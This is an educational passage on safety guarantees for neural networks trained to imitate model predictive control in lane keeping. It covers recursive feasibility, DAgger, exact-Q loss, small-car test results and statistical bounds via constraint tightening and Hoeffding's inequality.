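# Safety and assurance of neural vehicle controllers trained to replace model predictive control

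## Model predictive control of a car and the network that replaces it

Model predictive control (MPC) operates a machine by repeatedly planning ahead. A computer takes the machine's current state, uses a mathematical model to find the best sequence of commands for a short stretch of the future, and applies only the first command. It then measures the state again and makes a new plan. The method dates to the 1960s but, according to Grüne's *Nominal Model Predictive Control* (2013), had little impact until the chemical industry adopted it in the 1970s. Chemical plants change slowly enough that even the computers of that decade could finish each plan in time.

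A car's controller has much less time, since it may need to produce a new steering command fifty times a second. Engineers therefore sometimes run the MPC in advance, record its decisions in many situations, and train a neural network to reproduce them. This practice is called approximate MPC, the MPC is called the expert, and the network is called a neural policy. The network runs far faster than the optimisation. But the standard guarantees for MPC are theorems about the solution of an optimisation problem. The network does not solve one, so the theorems do not automatically apply to it, and several lines of research try to restore the guarantees or replace them.

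### A car keeping its lane

The running example comes from *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). A small-scale car follows a path around an indoor track at 0.15 metres per second. One control loop holds the speed, and the other uses either an MPC or a network to set the angle of the front wheels every 20 milliseconds. The equations of motion are the usual ones for a full-size car in gentle driving, with different values for mass and tyres.

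They start from the bicycle model, which merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one. Let v be the forward speed, w the sideways velocity, r the yaw rate (how fast the car turns about its vertical axis) and δ the steering angle. The car has mass m and rotational inertia I, and its front and rear axles lie at distances a and b from the centre of gravity. A prime marks a rate of change. Newton's laws for sideways motion and for turning then read

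m(w′ + vr) = F₁ + F₂

Ir′ = aF₁ − bF₂

where F₁ and F₂ are the sideways forces of the front and rear tyres:

F₁ = 2C₁(δ − (w + ar)/v)

F₂ = −2C₂(w − br)/v

The constants C₁ and C₂ measure tyre stiffness. Each force is proportional to the slip angle, the angle between the direction the wheel points and the direction it travels. This holds only for small slip angles. In a hard swerve or on ice, the real force levels off and the model overestimates the tyre's grip.

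Lane keeping needs the car's position relative to the road, so two more equations bring in the lateral error e (the distance from the reference line) and the heading error θ (the angle between car and line). With κ for the curvature of the road,

e′ = w + vθ

θ′ = r − vκ

The state of the system is the list x = (e, e′, θ, θ′): the two errors and their rates. When all four are zero, the car is on the line, points along it and stays there. Over one sampling interval the whole model collapses into

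x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) + Ed(k)

Here u is the steering angle and d = vκ is the yaw rate needed to follow the road. On a straight road d is zero. In a bend, the controller can compute d in advance if it has the shape of the road.

### The optimisation problem

At every step the MPC looks for the steering commands u(0), …, u(N−1) that minimise

ℓ(0) + ℓ(1) + … + ℓ(N−1) + T(x(N))

The stage cost ℓ(k) is a weighted sum of the squared errors, the squared steering angle and the squared change in steering since the previous command. T is a terminal cost on the final state x(N). The plan must obey the model, keep the steering angle within its limits (±28° on this car) and not change it too fast. The predicted states must also stay within limits, for example inside the lane, and x(N) must lie in a terminal set S.

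The last requirement matters because the plan is so short. Vu and colleagues use a horizon N of 10. If each planning step lasts as long as one command interval, the plan covers 0.2 seconds, or 3 centimetres of track. On a motorway at 30 metres per second, it would cover 6 metres. A car can be well inside its lane at the end of such a plan but heading out of it at an angle that no permitted steering can correct in time. The terminal set rules this out because it contains only states from which a simple controller, here u = Kx with fixed gains K, keeps the car within all limits for ever. *Explicit MPC for the constrained zonotope case with low-rank matrix updates* (Mihai, Stoican and colleagues, 2025) describes a common way to construct this set. The method starts with all permitted states in which Kx respects the steering limits, then removes the states that the simple controller would carry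 out of the set, and repeats this until there are none left to remove. For other manoeuvres, the terminal set may be a safe stop.

The smallest possible terminal set, the single point of zero error, is a poor choice. *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (2021) points out that shrinking the terminal set also shrinks the set of starting states from which a valid plan exists. A longer horizon recovers some of the lost states but requires more computation.

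Vu and colleagues make the limits on steering and steering rate hard, and the limits on the state and the terminal set soft. The optimiser may exceed a soft limit but incurs a penalty. This is sensible, because a gust of wind can push a car past a limit, and an MPC with hard limits would then have no solution. The soft version always has a solution, since holding the wheel still breaks no hard limit, but the solution isn't guaranteed to keep the car in its lane.

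### Why a valid plan now means a valid plan later

Take the version with hard limits, on a straight road. Two conditions tie the terminal set to the terminal cost. For every state x in S, the simple controller must lead to a next state x⁺ that is also in S, and the terminal cost must fall by at least the stage cost of that step:

T(x⁺) − T(x) ≤ −ℓ(x, Kx)

Suppose the best plan from the present state runs through x(1), x(2), … and ends at x(N) in S. The car executes u(0) and, if the model is right, arrives exactly at x(1). A valid plan from there is to execute the unused commands u(1), …, u(N−1), then the simple controller's command at x(N). The unused commands still meet every limit, and the extra step stays inside S. So if a valid plan exists now, one exists at every later step. This property is called recursive feasibility. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for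 Robotics* (2026) presents the argument as a shift of the old plan and an addition at its end.

Stability follows from the same bookkeeping. Write J(x) for the lowest total cost attainable from x. The shifted plan no longer contains ℓ(0), which the car has already incurred. It gains one step at the end, and by the inequality above that step adds nothing to the total. The solver can only improve on the shifted plan, so

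J(x(1)) ≤ J(x(0)) − ℓ(0)

J is positive whenever the car is off target and falls at every step by at least the stage cost. Such a quantity is a Lyapunov function, and under mild conditions on its size its steady decrease proves that the errors go to zero. (Because the cost also charges for changes of steering, the state in this argument has to include the previous steering command.)

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Grüne shows that an MPC without any terminal set or terminal cost can still be stable if the horizon is long enough, because J then falls by at least a fixed fraction of the stage cost. *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints* (Perez, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) instead extends the plan by some extra steps and multiplies the cost of that tail by a weight λ. The proof assumes that the unweighted tail cost guides the system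 to the target from a small neighbourhood around it, defined as the states where that cost is at most β. Let d be the least stage cost outside the neighbourhood. A plan that fails to reach the neighbourhood costs at least d at each of N steps and more than λβ for the tail. If the best plan from a starting state costs at most Nd + λβ, it must therefore reach the neighbourhood, and the proof covers all such states. A larger λ enlarges the set of states covered.

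An MPC without a terminal set therefore needs a different proof, and studies of vehicle control do not always include one. *Neural Network Based Model Predictive Control for an Autonomous Vehicle* (Costa Vianna, Goubault and Putot, 2021) sets out to replace an MPC that minimises the squared distance to the reference path over 20 steps and has neither a terminal set nor a terminal cost. Vu and colleagues include both, but they require only non-negative terminal weights, which do not by themselves guarantee the decrease above. A network that perfectly copied an MPC without such a proof would drive the same way but would also lack the proof.

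### What the proof takes for granted

The shifted plan is valid because the car arrives exactly where the model predicted. Grüne calls this the nominal case, in which the mismatch between the model and the real system is small enough to neglect. For a car, this means that the tyres stay in their linear range, the speed is known and there is no wind. Constraint tightening, which plans with stricter limits than the real ones, is one way to allow for the mismatch.

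The proof also assumes that the state is known. Grüne lists this among the drawbacks of MPC, since in practice an estimator has to reconstruct the state from measurements. In the car of Vu and colleagues, software extracts the lane boundaries from the images of a forward-facing camera and uses them to calculate lateral error, heading error and curvature. The controller treats these values as correct even when they are wrong.

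The solver also has to finish before the next command is due. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* lists incomplete solves, disturbances, estimation errors and changing constraints as matters that need additional analysis. Constraints often change in traffic. When another car cuts in, the shifted plan still reflects the old constraints and may cause a collision with that car.

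### Replacing the solver

Costa Vianna and colleagues timed the MPC and a network on a 1.9-gigahertz laptop-class processor. The MPC took 6.75 milliseconds per command. The network, with three hidden layers of ten neurons, took 5.84 microseconds, about a thousandth of that. The MPC's time would fit into a 20-millisecond interval on that processor, so the case for replacing it is stronger on small embedded computers, which are slower, and with nonlinear tyre models, which make the optimisation harder.

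Variation in solving time matters as well as the average. A solver works in iterations, and the number it needs can depend on the state and on which limits come into play. The slow cases may therefore be the tight bends and near-violations in which a late command does most harm. A network performs the same arithmetic for every input. Schildbach, Zeilinger and colleagues, in *Input-To-State Stabilization of Low-Complexity Model Predictive Controllers for Linear Systems*, describe the aim of research on less computationally demanding MPC as keeping feasibility, stability and robustness while making the computing load both smaller and predictable. Their own method keeps an optimisation-based structure and combines the commands of any controller that needs little computation with the shifted plan from the previous step. Fast solvers are another alternative, and some already run on low-cost microcontrollers.

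Explicit MPC avoids solving the optimization online by solving it beforehand for all states. For a linear model with a quadratic cost, the MPC command is a piecewise affine function of the state. The state space splits into regions with flat sides, and within each region the command is a fixed matrix times the state plus a constant. Explicit MPC computes and stores all the regions, so the car only has to look up the one that contains its current state. This method is exact and keeps every guarantee of the original controller.

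The difficulty is the number of regions, because every combination of active limits may produce its own feedback law, as *On the Sample Complexity of Imitation Learning for Smoothed Model Predictive Control* (2023) explains. In the lane-keeping problem, each of ten steering commands can sit at its upper limit, at its lower limit or in between, and so can each of ten changes of steering. That makes 3²⁰ combinations, about 3.5 billion, before counting any lane limits. Most never occur, but the number of regions still grows with the horizon. *Embedded Model Predictive Controller on Low-Cost Low-End Microcontroller for Electrical Drives* (2021) reports 13 regions for a horizon of two steps and 59 for three. Program memory use rose from 49% to 92% of the chip's 33 kilobytes, and longer horizons no longer fitted. Because the chip has so little memory, these figures are better evidence of the growth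 rate than of the limit for a car. Lane keeping is also difficult because the command depends on fifteen numbers (four error states, the previous steering angle and ten values of curvature ahead), and because the matrices A and B change with speed, so each speed would need its own table.

A network can be far more compact. In *Efficient Representation and Approximation of Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning*, Karg and Lucia (2018) proved that networks of rectified linear units, which output the larger of zero and a weighted sum of their inputs, can represent any explicit MPC law exactly. They also point out that the number of affine pieces such a network can represent grows exponentially with the number of layers, while its memory grows only linearly. However, the exact networks in the proof may need as many layers as the law has pieces, and training is not guaranteed to find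 them.

In practice, the network only approximates the MPC's control law. The network of Vu and colleagues has two hidden layers of 32 units and 1,377 parameters. Its units are smooth, whereas the control law has kinks. It receives the lateral and heading errors but not their rates, and four samples of curvature where the MPC uses ten. Two situations in which the MPC would give different commands can therefore give the network the same input. Imitation training can make the approximation error small on the situations in the data, but can't eliminate it everywhere.

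If the network's command differs even slightly from u(0), the proof no longer applies, because the car does not reach x(1), where the unused part of the plan starts. The new state may still have a valid plan, but the proof does not guarantee one. In closed loop, these deviations can also add up, because each command affects the network's next input.

### What a guarantee can claim

Claims about neural controllers come in three strengths. The strongest is a proof that a property holds for every starting state in a set. The MPC theorems above are of this kind. Such a proof applies only to the model and to states in the set.

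A statistical bound is a weaker guarantee that concerns states drawn at random from some distribution. With 99% confidence, for example, the controller fails on fewer than 1% of draws. If each run is scored only as a pass or a failure, 459 independent runs without a failure are enough to support that statement, since 0.99 to the power 459 is just under 0.01. This method takes little effort and works for controllers too complicated for a proof. However, it doesn't reveal which states fail, and the bound no longer applies when the distribution changes, so a bound for dry roads in daylight doesn't cover night or rain.

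Other evidence comes from tests. Costa Vianna and colleagues' network stayed within 0.39 centimetres of the MPC's path over two simulated laps of a race track that was not in the training data. When they trained it only on straight lines, the maximum deviation rose to 4.6 centimetres. Tătulea-Codrean, Mariani and Engell, in *Design and Simulation of a Machine-learning and Model Predictive Control Approach*, trained a network to drive a simulated one-tenth-scale race car. Its commands differed from the expert's by an average of 3.75% on the training track and 7.3% on a scaled-down Nürburgring. The network completed both tracks, but they still recommend retraining it for each new track before using it on the car. Results like these are good evidence that a method works at all, but they provide little information about how it handles rare events.

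Vu and colleagues offer both a proof and a track test, and neither makes the other redundant. The proof is the stronger form of claim, but it establishes stability only for a linear model in which the effect of the bends has been cancelled and the steering has no limit. The test included the real tyres, the camera and the bends, but only for a few runs at walking pace or less. In the test, their best network had a typical (root-mean-square) lateral error of 3.9 centimetres, against 4.2 for the MPC.

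Which property a guarantee covers matters as much as how strong the guarantee is. Stability means that the car returns to the line and stays near it. A car that starts 30 centimetres to the left of the line, swings a metre to the right and then settles is stable, even though it may have entered the next lane. Constraint satisfaction means that the car stays within its limits at every step. A car that weaves forever between the lane markings satisfies the lane constraint but is not asymptotically stable.

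The four error states describe the car relative to a line and include no other road users, so keeping them small does not rule out collisions. A perfectly centred car will drive into a lorry stopped in its path. To prevent this, the lorry has to be added to the control problem as a constraint, which requires a sensor that detects it and, if it moves, a prediction of where it will go. Any guarantee then depends on both the detection and the prediction. Even this would not be enough in the running example, because a separate loop controls the speed and the steering controller cannot brake.

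## Training the network on the controller's decisions

The simplest way to train the network is behaviour cloning, in which engineers choose a large number of states, solve the MPC problem for each one, and fit the network to the resulting state-command pairs.

### Sampling, solving and fitting

MathWorks' *Imitate MPC Controller for Lane Keeping Assist*, a worked example for users of the company's Matlab software, goes through the whole procedure. Each sample consists of random values for six numbers: the car's sideways velocity, yaw rate, lateral error and heading error, the previous steering angle, and the yaw rate needed to follow the road. The MPC computes a steering angle for each sample. The example sets aside 10% of the samples for checks during training and 5% for a final test, and fits a network with three hidden layers of 45 units to the rest. Write π(x) for the network's command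 in state x and u\*(x) for the MPC's. Training adjusts the network's weights to minimise the average of

(π(x) − u\*(x))²

over the training data. The last layer squeezes the output into a range of about ±60°, so the network respects that steering limit for every input. Nothing comparable limits how fast the steering changes from one step to the next. On the test samples, the root-mean-square error is 0.026 radians, or 1.5°.

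The choice of samples matters as much as the fitting. Random sampling covers unusual states but is wasteful. Even a grid with only ten values for each of the six inputs would need a million MPC solutions, many for states the car never enters. Recording the MPC while it drives captures the most important states but few others. Costa Vianna and colleagues compromised by starting the car at random positions relative to straight, wavy and spiral paths. They also varied the network's inputs. Networks given the next 20 reference points stayed closer to the MPC's path than networks given only the nearest point and the path's direction there.

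### Why a small average error can still mean a bad drive

Very different networks can have a root-mean-square error of 1.5°. One might be wrong by 1.5° on every sample, while another might match the MPC perfectly on 99% of samples and be wrong by 15° on the remaining 1%, which could be the sharpest corrections near the edge of the lane. MathWorks also compares the network with the MPC in closed loop, but only for 30 steps from one random starting state.

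Collecting the data from the MPC's own driving creates a deeper problem. A good MPC keeps the car within a few centimetres of the line, so the data contain hardly any states half a metre away from it. If the network steers slightly too far left, the car drifts left and the next input resembles the training data a little less. The network's error is then likely to be larger, which pushes the car further from the line. The network's own errors therefore cause a form of distribution shift, a mismatch between the states in the training data and those the car meets in operation.

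More expert demonstrations of the same kind don't help much. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a simple controller to steer a kart in a racing game from the screen image, with a human player as the expert. They counted how often the kart fell off the track, and additional laps by the human did not reduce the number of falls. The laps were very similar and contained few examples of how to recover from a mistake.

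The classical theory puts a number on this. Let each time step cost between 0 and 1, let a drive last T steps, and let ε be the probability that the network's command differs from the expert's in a state that the expert visits. Then

cost of network ≤ cost of expert + T²ε

The bound on the extra cost is T²ε because a first mistake can happen at any of T steps, with probability ε at each, and can add up to T to the total cost. After that mistake, the network may be in states unlike those it was trained on and make mistakes for the rest of the drive. Ross and colleagues point out that the cost does grow this way in some problems. At 50 commands a second, a one-minute drive has 3,000 steps. If the network makes one mistake in 10,000 commands, the bound allows an extra cost of 900 out of a possible 3,000.

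### The DAgger loop

The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It collects the expert's decisions in the states that the network itself reaches:

1. Drive with the expert, record states and commands, and train a first network.
2. Drive with the network and record the states that it reaches.
3. Find out what the expert would have done in each of these states.
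4. Add the new pairs to all the earlier data, train a new network, and return to step 2.

After the last round of training, the engineer keeps the network that performed best in validation. In the kart game, the controller almost never fell off the track after five rounds, and never did after fifteen.

An MPC is a more convenient expert for this than a human, because a computer can solve it for the recorded states after the drive. A human would have to keep steering a car that doesn't respond. The second step is awkward on a real car because the early networks may drive badly. Ross and colleagues let the expert choose some of the commands at first, with a probability that falls towards zero. Vu and colleagues let only networks with a stability certificate drive, and the MPC takes over under predefined conditions. A variant called DropoutDAgger takes the network's uncertainty into account.

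DAgger has a better bound. Let ε now be the error of the best single network on all the states collected over the rounds, and let u be the largest extra cost that one wrong command can cause if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Some network in the sequence then satisfies

cost of network ≤ cost of expert + uTε + a constant

If the expert recovers from any mistake within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only linearly with the length of the drive. With u = 10, the extra cost of the one-minute drive above would be 3 plus the constant, instead of 900.

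The theorem relies on strong assumptions. If a single wrong command can put the car in a ditch, u is as large as T and the advantage disappears. The number of rounds must grow roughly in proportion to uT, which means tens of thousands for this drive, while the experiments used twenty. The proof also requires a strongly convex training loss. The linear controller in the kart game meets this condition, but a neural network's loss is not convex in its weights. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect DAgger to help a neural policy, but does not guarantee that it will.

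### Steering is not multiple choice

Both bounds are also poorly suited to steering because they count any difference between the two commands as a mistake. That makes sense for pressing buttons in a game, but it also counts a network as mistaken when it steers 2.01° where the MPC would steer 2.00°. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner can approximate a smooth function ever more closely from samples and still almost never match it exactly. So ε is close to 1, and the quadratic bound exceeds the highest possible cost. The linear bound has the same defect unless the training loss itself is an upper bound on the cost of driving.

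The result is worse if the size of the error is measured instead. Simchowitz and colleagues construct systems in which the closed-loop error grows at least in proportion to 1.05 to the power of the number of steps, up to a ceiling. Over 100 steps, or two seconds of steering commands, that is a factor of about 130. The error grows even though disturbances die out in these systems, both with the expert in control and with no control. The construction pairs two systems with two experts, each of which stabilises its own system but would destabilise the other. The demonstrations are not enough to determine which system the learner faces.

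This is a worst case. Unlike the learner in the proof, an engineer replacing an MPC has the MPC's model of the car. Simchowitz and colleagues show that the exponential growth disappears if the learner knows the dynamics and considers only networks that stabilise them. The extra cost is then at most a constant times the average imitation error. This is a strong reason to analyse the stability of the network and car together, although the benefit depends on how well the model describes the car.

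Better data can also prevent errors from growing. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) add random noise to the expert's commands while it drives but record the commands without the noise. The noise pushes the system off its usual path, so the data include the expert's corrections. They keep some drives noise-free because training only on noisy drives leaves a lasting error. The method needs a single round of data collection and performed about as well as DAgger-like methods on a simulated running robot. The proof assumes that the expert recovers from disturbances and that its commands vary smoothly with the state. An MPC's control law has kinks, so it meets the smoothness condition only approximately.

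Zhang and colleagues also analyse action chunking, in which the network outputs several commands at once and the system executes them without measuring the state in between. This limits the growth of errors, but only in systems that settle without feedback. A car doesn't, because even a small heading error will eventually take it out of the lane if the wheels are held straight.

Distribution shift remains a practical problem in much larger driving networks. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) reports that networks that drive from camera images still learn mostly from fixed sets of expert data. Additional DAgger-style training raised the score of one such network by 5.3 points on a simulated benchmark. The expert was a driving program with access to the simulator's internal information. Other work looks for more efficient ways to choose the states. *An Integrated Architecture for Data-Efficient Real-Time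 Neural Imitation* (2026) proposes an alternative to DAgger and tests it on a physical pendulum. The method is designed for MPCs that minimise the time to reach a target, whose commands tend to jump between their limits.

### Charging for the consequences of an error

Behaviour cloning and DAgger both penalise the difference between the network's command and the MPC's, regardless of its effect. The MPC can supply a more informative penalty by calculating how much a wrong command would worsen its objective. Vu and colleagues use this penalty as their exact-Q loss. *Imitation Learning from Nonlinear MPC via the Exact Q-Loss* (Ghezzi, Hoffman and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea three years earlier.

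Suppose the network steers 5° where the MPC would steer 3°. The solver fixes the first command of the plan at 5° and chooses the remaining ones as well as it can. Write Q(x, u) for the total cost of the best plan that starts with command u. The loss is the extra cost

Q(x, π(x)) − Q(x, u\*(x))

This is never negative, because no first command is cheaper than the MPC's own. If the MPC's choice is unique, the loss is zero only when the network makes the same choice. (Other methods dispense with the expert's commands and train the network on the cost directly.)

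A second-order expansion shows how this differs from behaviour cloning. Let δ be the steering error. For small δ,

Q(x, u\* + δ) − Q(x, u\*) ≈ gδ + ½hδ²

where g and h are the first and second derivatives of Q with respect to the first command. If u\* lies strictly inside the limits, g is zero, because the slope at a minimum is zero. The extra cost is then ½hδ², so equal steering errors have different costs wherever h differs. For the linear car model with no limit active,

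½h = ρ + σ + BᵀPB

Here ρ is the weight on the squared steering angle, σ is the weight on the squared change in steering, B describes the effect of steering on the next state, and P is the matrix of the quadratic cost from the next state onwards. The last term is the cost of the future deviation that the error causes.

None of these quantities depends on where the car is. Vu and colleagues acknowledge that a different position or a different bend ahead does not by itself change h. With a single steering command, the exact-Q loss on an easy stretch at constant speed is therefore the behaviour-cloning loss multiplied by a constant.

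The two losses differ when a limit becomes active, or when the speed or the weights change. Suppose a toy system has next state x + u, and its controller plans two steps ahead to minimise the sum of the squares of the two commands and the two resulting states. With no limits, the cost after the best second command is u² + 1.5(x + u)², and an error δ in the first command adds 2.5δ². Now suppose the second command can differ from the first by at most 0.1, and the system starts at x = 1. The best plan without this limit would change the command by 0.4, so the limit is active. Any error in the first command then carries over in full to the second and adds 7δ², nearly three times as much. Something similar happens in a car when the steering cannot turn back fast enough after a sharp correction. If the MPC's own command is at a limit, g is generally not zero, so the cost grows in proportion to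 δ rather than δ², and even small errors raise it substantially.

The method trains slowly because calculating how the loss changes with the network's command requires solving an optimisation problem for every sample each time the network changes. In tests by Ghezzi and colleagues, behaviour cloning processed 152 batches of 32 samples per second, while the exact-Q loss processed 4. A quadratic approximation of the problem raised this to 15.

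The tests of the losses used a simulated cart that balances a pole, with ten networks for each loss and 2,000 starting states. All the networks learned from DAgger-style data. At medium difficulty, 22.5% of the runs with behaviour cloning violated a limit, compared with 9.0% with the exact-Q loss and 8.8% with the approximation. The average cost was similar for all three and higher than the MPC's. These results fit the theory, in which the losses differ most near limits. However, the figures leave out the worst 1% of runs to reduce the influence of cases in which the network failed to stabilise the system, and those runs matter most for safety.

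### The test on the small car

Vu and colleagues compared three training methods on their car at 0.15 metres per second: behaviour cloning, the exact-Q loss, and a hybrid that combines both with a term for the stability certificate. They tested each with and without DAgger. The lateral errors below are root-mean-square values from an external camera-based positioning system. The extra cost is the average exact-Q loss during the drive.

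| Controller | Lateral error (m) | Extra cost | Change in steering per step (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPC | 0.0415 | 0 by definition | 6.41 |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.0565 | 0.0216 | 0.61 |
| Behaviour cloning with DAgger | 0.0466 | 0.0097 | 1.06 |
| Exact-Q | 0.0558 | 0.0152 | 0.81 |
| Exact-Q with DAgger | 0.0394 | 0.0192 | 1.40 |
| Hybrid | 0.0430 | 0.0350 | 7.67 |
| Hybrid with DAgger | 0.0388 | 0.0165 | 2.00 |

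DAgger reduced the lateral error by 18% for behaviour cloning, 29% for exact-Q and 10% for the hybrid. This is the most convincing result of the test because it is consistent across all three cases and agrees with both the theory and the kart experiment.

The comparison between the losses is harder to interpret. Behaviour cloning with DAgger copied the MPC's steering most closely, with an average error of 1.82°, but its lateral error was 20% higher than that of the hybrid with DAgger. Vu and colleagues rightly take this as support for their argument that closeness to the expert's command is not the same as good driving. But behaviour cloning with DAgger also had the lowest extra cost, even though it was not trained on the exact-Q loss. The hybrid without DAgger had the highest extra cost and still tracked better than either version of behaviour cloning. So in this test extra cost, the exact-Q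 measure, predicted tracking no better than steering error did.

Two of the networks trained with DAgger also tracked better than the MPC they had learned from. The MPC's steering changed by 6.41° per step, which suggests that it was reacting to noise in the camera's estimates. A small network may average out some of that noise and so steer more smoothly, though the experiment doesn't test this explanation. The difference may also be chance, since the best network beat the MPC by only 2.7 millimetres and Vu and colleagues report no spread between repeated runs.

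A test on one slow indoor track can show that the camera, network and steering work together on real hardware, but not that the methods would rank the same elsewhere, especially at higher speeds. The sideways acceleration caused by a steering error is roughly v²δ/L, where v is the speed, δ is the steering error in radians and L is the distance between the axles. For the small car, with L assumed to be 20 centimetres, an error of 1.82° produces about 0.004 metres per second squared, and the controller has plenty of time to correct it. The same error would be dangerous in a full-size car at a motorway speed of 30 metres per second, where the formula gives more than 10 metres per second squared. Ordinary tyres can't deliver that much, so the linear tyre model would fail before the car reached that acceleration.

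### Learning without an expert, and copying without a network

In reinforcement learning, the network learns by trial and error from a reward instead of copying an expert. Costa Vianna and colleagues compared it with supervised learning in their simulation. The reward was the negative squared distance to the reference path, which is close to the MPC's objective. They could not get a precise controller from a small network, so they used one with hidden layers of 400 and 300 neurons. Its path deviated from the MPC's by up to 0.97 centimetres and by 0.49 on average. The much smaller supervised network deviated by up to 0.39 centimetres and by 0.077 on average, and a different activation function cut the maximum to 0.17. The larger network took 0.11 milliseconds per command, which is about 60 times faster than the MPC but nearly 20 times slower than the supervised network.

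The comparison somewhat favours supervised learning, because it scores each network by its distance from the MPC's path and only the supervised network was trained to copy the MPC. The simulated car also followed the MPC's model exactly. Costa Vianna and colleagues mention earlier work in which reinforcement learning outperformed MPC when the model contained errors, but they did not test this themselves. Their results give little reason to prefer reinforcement learning when a good MPC and a good model are available.

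Other functions that take little compute can replace the network. *Real-time Gaussian Process based Approximate Model Predictive Trajectory Tracking Control* (Rose, Theiner and Findeisen, 2026) uses a Gaussian process, which stores solved examples and predicts the command for a new state from that state's similarity to each example. Prediction time grows with the number of stored examples, so the method is fast only if it needs few of them.

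Rose and colleagues keep the learning problem small in three ways. First, they describe the car relative to the path, as in the lane-keeping model, and keep only the path's curvature at the current point. This reduces the description of the reference from 163 numbers to one and leaves four inputs: distance from the path, heading error, speed and curvature. Second, they calculate the steering angle for the bend from simple geometry, so the Gaussian process learns only the correction to it. Third, they choose the training examples greedily. In each round they sample many states, solve the MPC for them, and add the one with the largest prediction error.

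With 1,000 training examples, the Gaussian process took a median of 0.05 milliseconds to compute a command on a laptop-class processor, against 0.27 for a fast MPC solver. On a small car at 0.5 metres per second, both controllers stayed within 2 centimetres of the path, but the Gaussian process had an average cost of 0.0092, about 14% higher than the MPC's 0.0081. The Gaussian process ran on the car's Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, and updated its command every millisecond, whereas the MPC ran on an external PC and updated every 5 milliseconds. Because of these differences, the comparison shows that the approximation is practical but doesn't isolate the effect of the approximation error. The MPC also limited only speed and steering, not the car's position, so the test didn't check whether the approximation would keep the car within a lane boundary.

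The greedy selection targets the largest error found so far instead of the average, which makes it better suited to a safety argument. But it searches only sampled states, and the error between them may be larger.

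## Statistical guarantees from treating the network's error as a disturbance

Since training cannot remove the approximation error everywhere, an engineer can design the expert so that small errors do no harm. Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, turned this idea into a complete procedure for nonlinear systems. They write the network's command as the MPC's command plus a disturbance d:

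π(x) = u\*(x) + d

An input disturbance d affects a car in the same way whether it comes from a network's error or a loose steering linkage. If an MPC keeps its guarantees under any input disturbance no larger than η, then a network that imitates it with an error of at most η in every state the car reaches has the same guarantees. The designer must therefore build such an MPC and show that the network is accurate enough.

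### An MPC with room for error

A robust MPC is one that keeps its guarantees under bounded disturbances. The ordinary proof fails because a disturbance can leave the system slightly away from x(1), and the plan's unused commands may then carry it across a limit that the original plan reached but did not cross. Hertneck and colleagues prevent this with constraint tightening, which makes the planning limits strict enough that a slightly displaced plan stays within the real ones.

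How much tightening is enough depends on two properties of the system. An input error of size |d| must shift the next state by at most λ|d|, for some known constant λ. There must also be a feedback law that steers the system back towards a planned trajectory after a small displacement, so that the gap shrinks at every step to at most q times its previous size, with q below 1. This feedback law appears only in the proof, and the controller never executes it. At step k of the plan, the limits on the state then shrink by the fraction

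ε(k) = ε(1 + q + q² + … + q^(k−1))

where ε is proportional to both η and λ. The present state needs no margin, and the margin grows along the plan but levels off towards ε/(1 − q). The limits on the commands shrink by the same fraction, after an initial cut of η that leaves room for the error itself.

The shifted plan remains feasible because the margin grows with each step ahead. A state k + 1 steps ahead in the old plan has a margin of ε(k+1). One step later, it is only k steps ahead and needs a margin of only ε(k). The difference, εqᵏ, is exactly the room needed for a displacement that arose at the latest step and has since shrunk k times.

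From every state in the terminal set, the simple controller must also lead back into the set with enough slack to absorb the remaining displacement. If all these conditions hold, a valid tightened plan exists at every step, the system always stays within its real limits, and it settles in a small region around the target. If η is small enough for that region to lie inside the terminal set, the simple controller can take over there and bring the system exactly to the target.

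The network error that can be tolerated depends heavily on the assumption that gaps shrink. An older form of tightening assumes that a displacement may grow at every step by the largest factor the equations allow. Hertneck and colleagues calculated that in their example this method would tolerate an error of at most 10⁻⁴¹, which no network could achieve. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees*, still use this kind of tightening, with growth of up to 20% per step. This works because their plan has only five steps. Over 180 steps, the same growth would multiply a displacement by more than 10¹⁴.

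*Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) warns that tightening the limits may make the controller overcautious and reduce its performance. In Hertneck and colleagues' example, ε is 0.0022 and q is about 0.9956, so the limits have shrunk by 27% after 180 steps. For comparison, a car 1.8 metres wide in a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres of room on each side, and a 27% cut would remove 23 centimetres of it.

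### From simulated runs to a probability

No test can compare the network with the MPC in every state. Hertneck and colleagues therefore draw a random starting state from which the tightened MPC has a valid plan, and simulate the closed loop with the network in control. At each step they solve the MPC problem and compare the two commands. A run passes if the error stays at or below η until the system reaches the terminal set. The simple controller keeps the system safe from then on, so a finite simulation supports a claim about all later time.

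Testing whole runs is stricter than testing single states. If the network met the error bound in 99.9% of states and its errors at different steps were independent, only about 84% of runs with 180 steps would pass. According to the review *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control* (2023), some published methods apply their statistics to single states and others to closed-loop trajectories. Only the trajectory statistics directly estimate how often a run will go well.

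The share of runs that pass is an estimate of the true probability of passing, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the two can differ. Let μ be the true probability and m the share that passes among p independent runs. For any margin t,

P(|m − μ| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2pt²)

Setting the right-hand side to a small number δ and solving for t gives, with confidence of at least 1 − δ,

μ ≥ m − √(ln(2/δ) / 2p)

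The inequality requires only independent runs from a fixed distribution. It holds regardless of how large the network is or how complicated the equations of motion are, which is the main attraction of the method.

### The reactor

Hertneck and colleagues tried the procedure on a simulated chemical reactor, a common test problem. The reactor has two state variables, temperature and concentration, and one command, the coolant flow. The controller must hold the reactor at an operating point that is unstable without control. The MPC plans 180 steps ahead.

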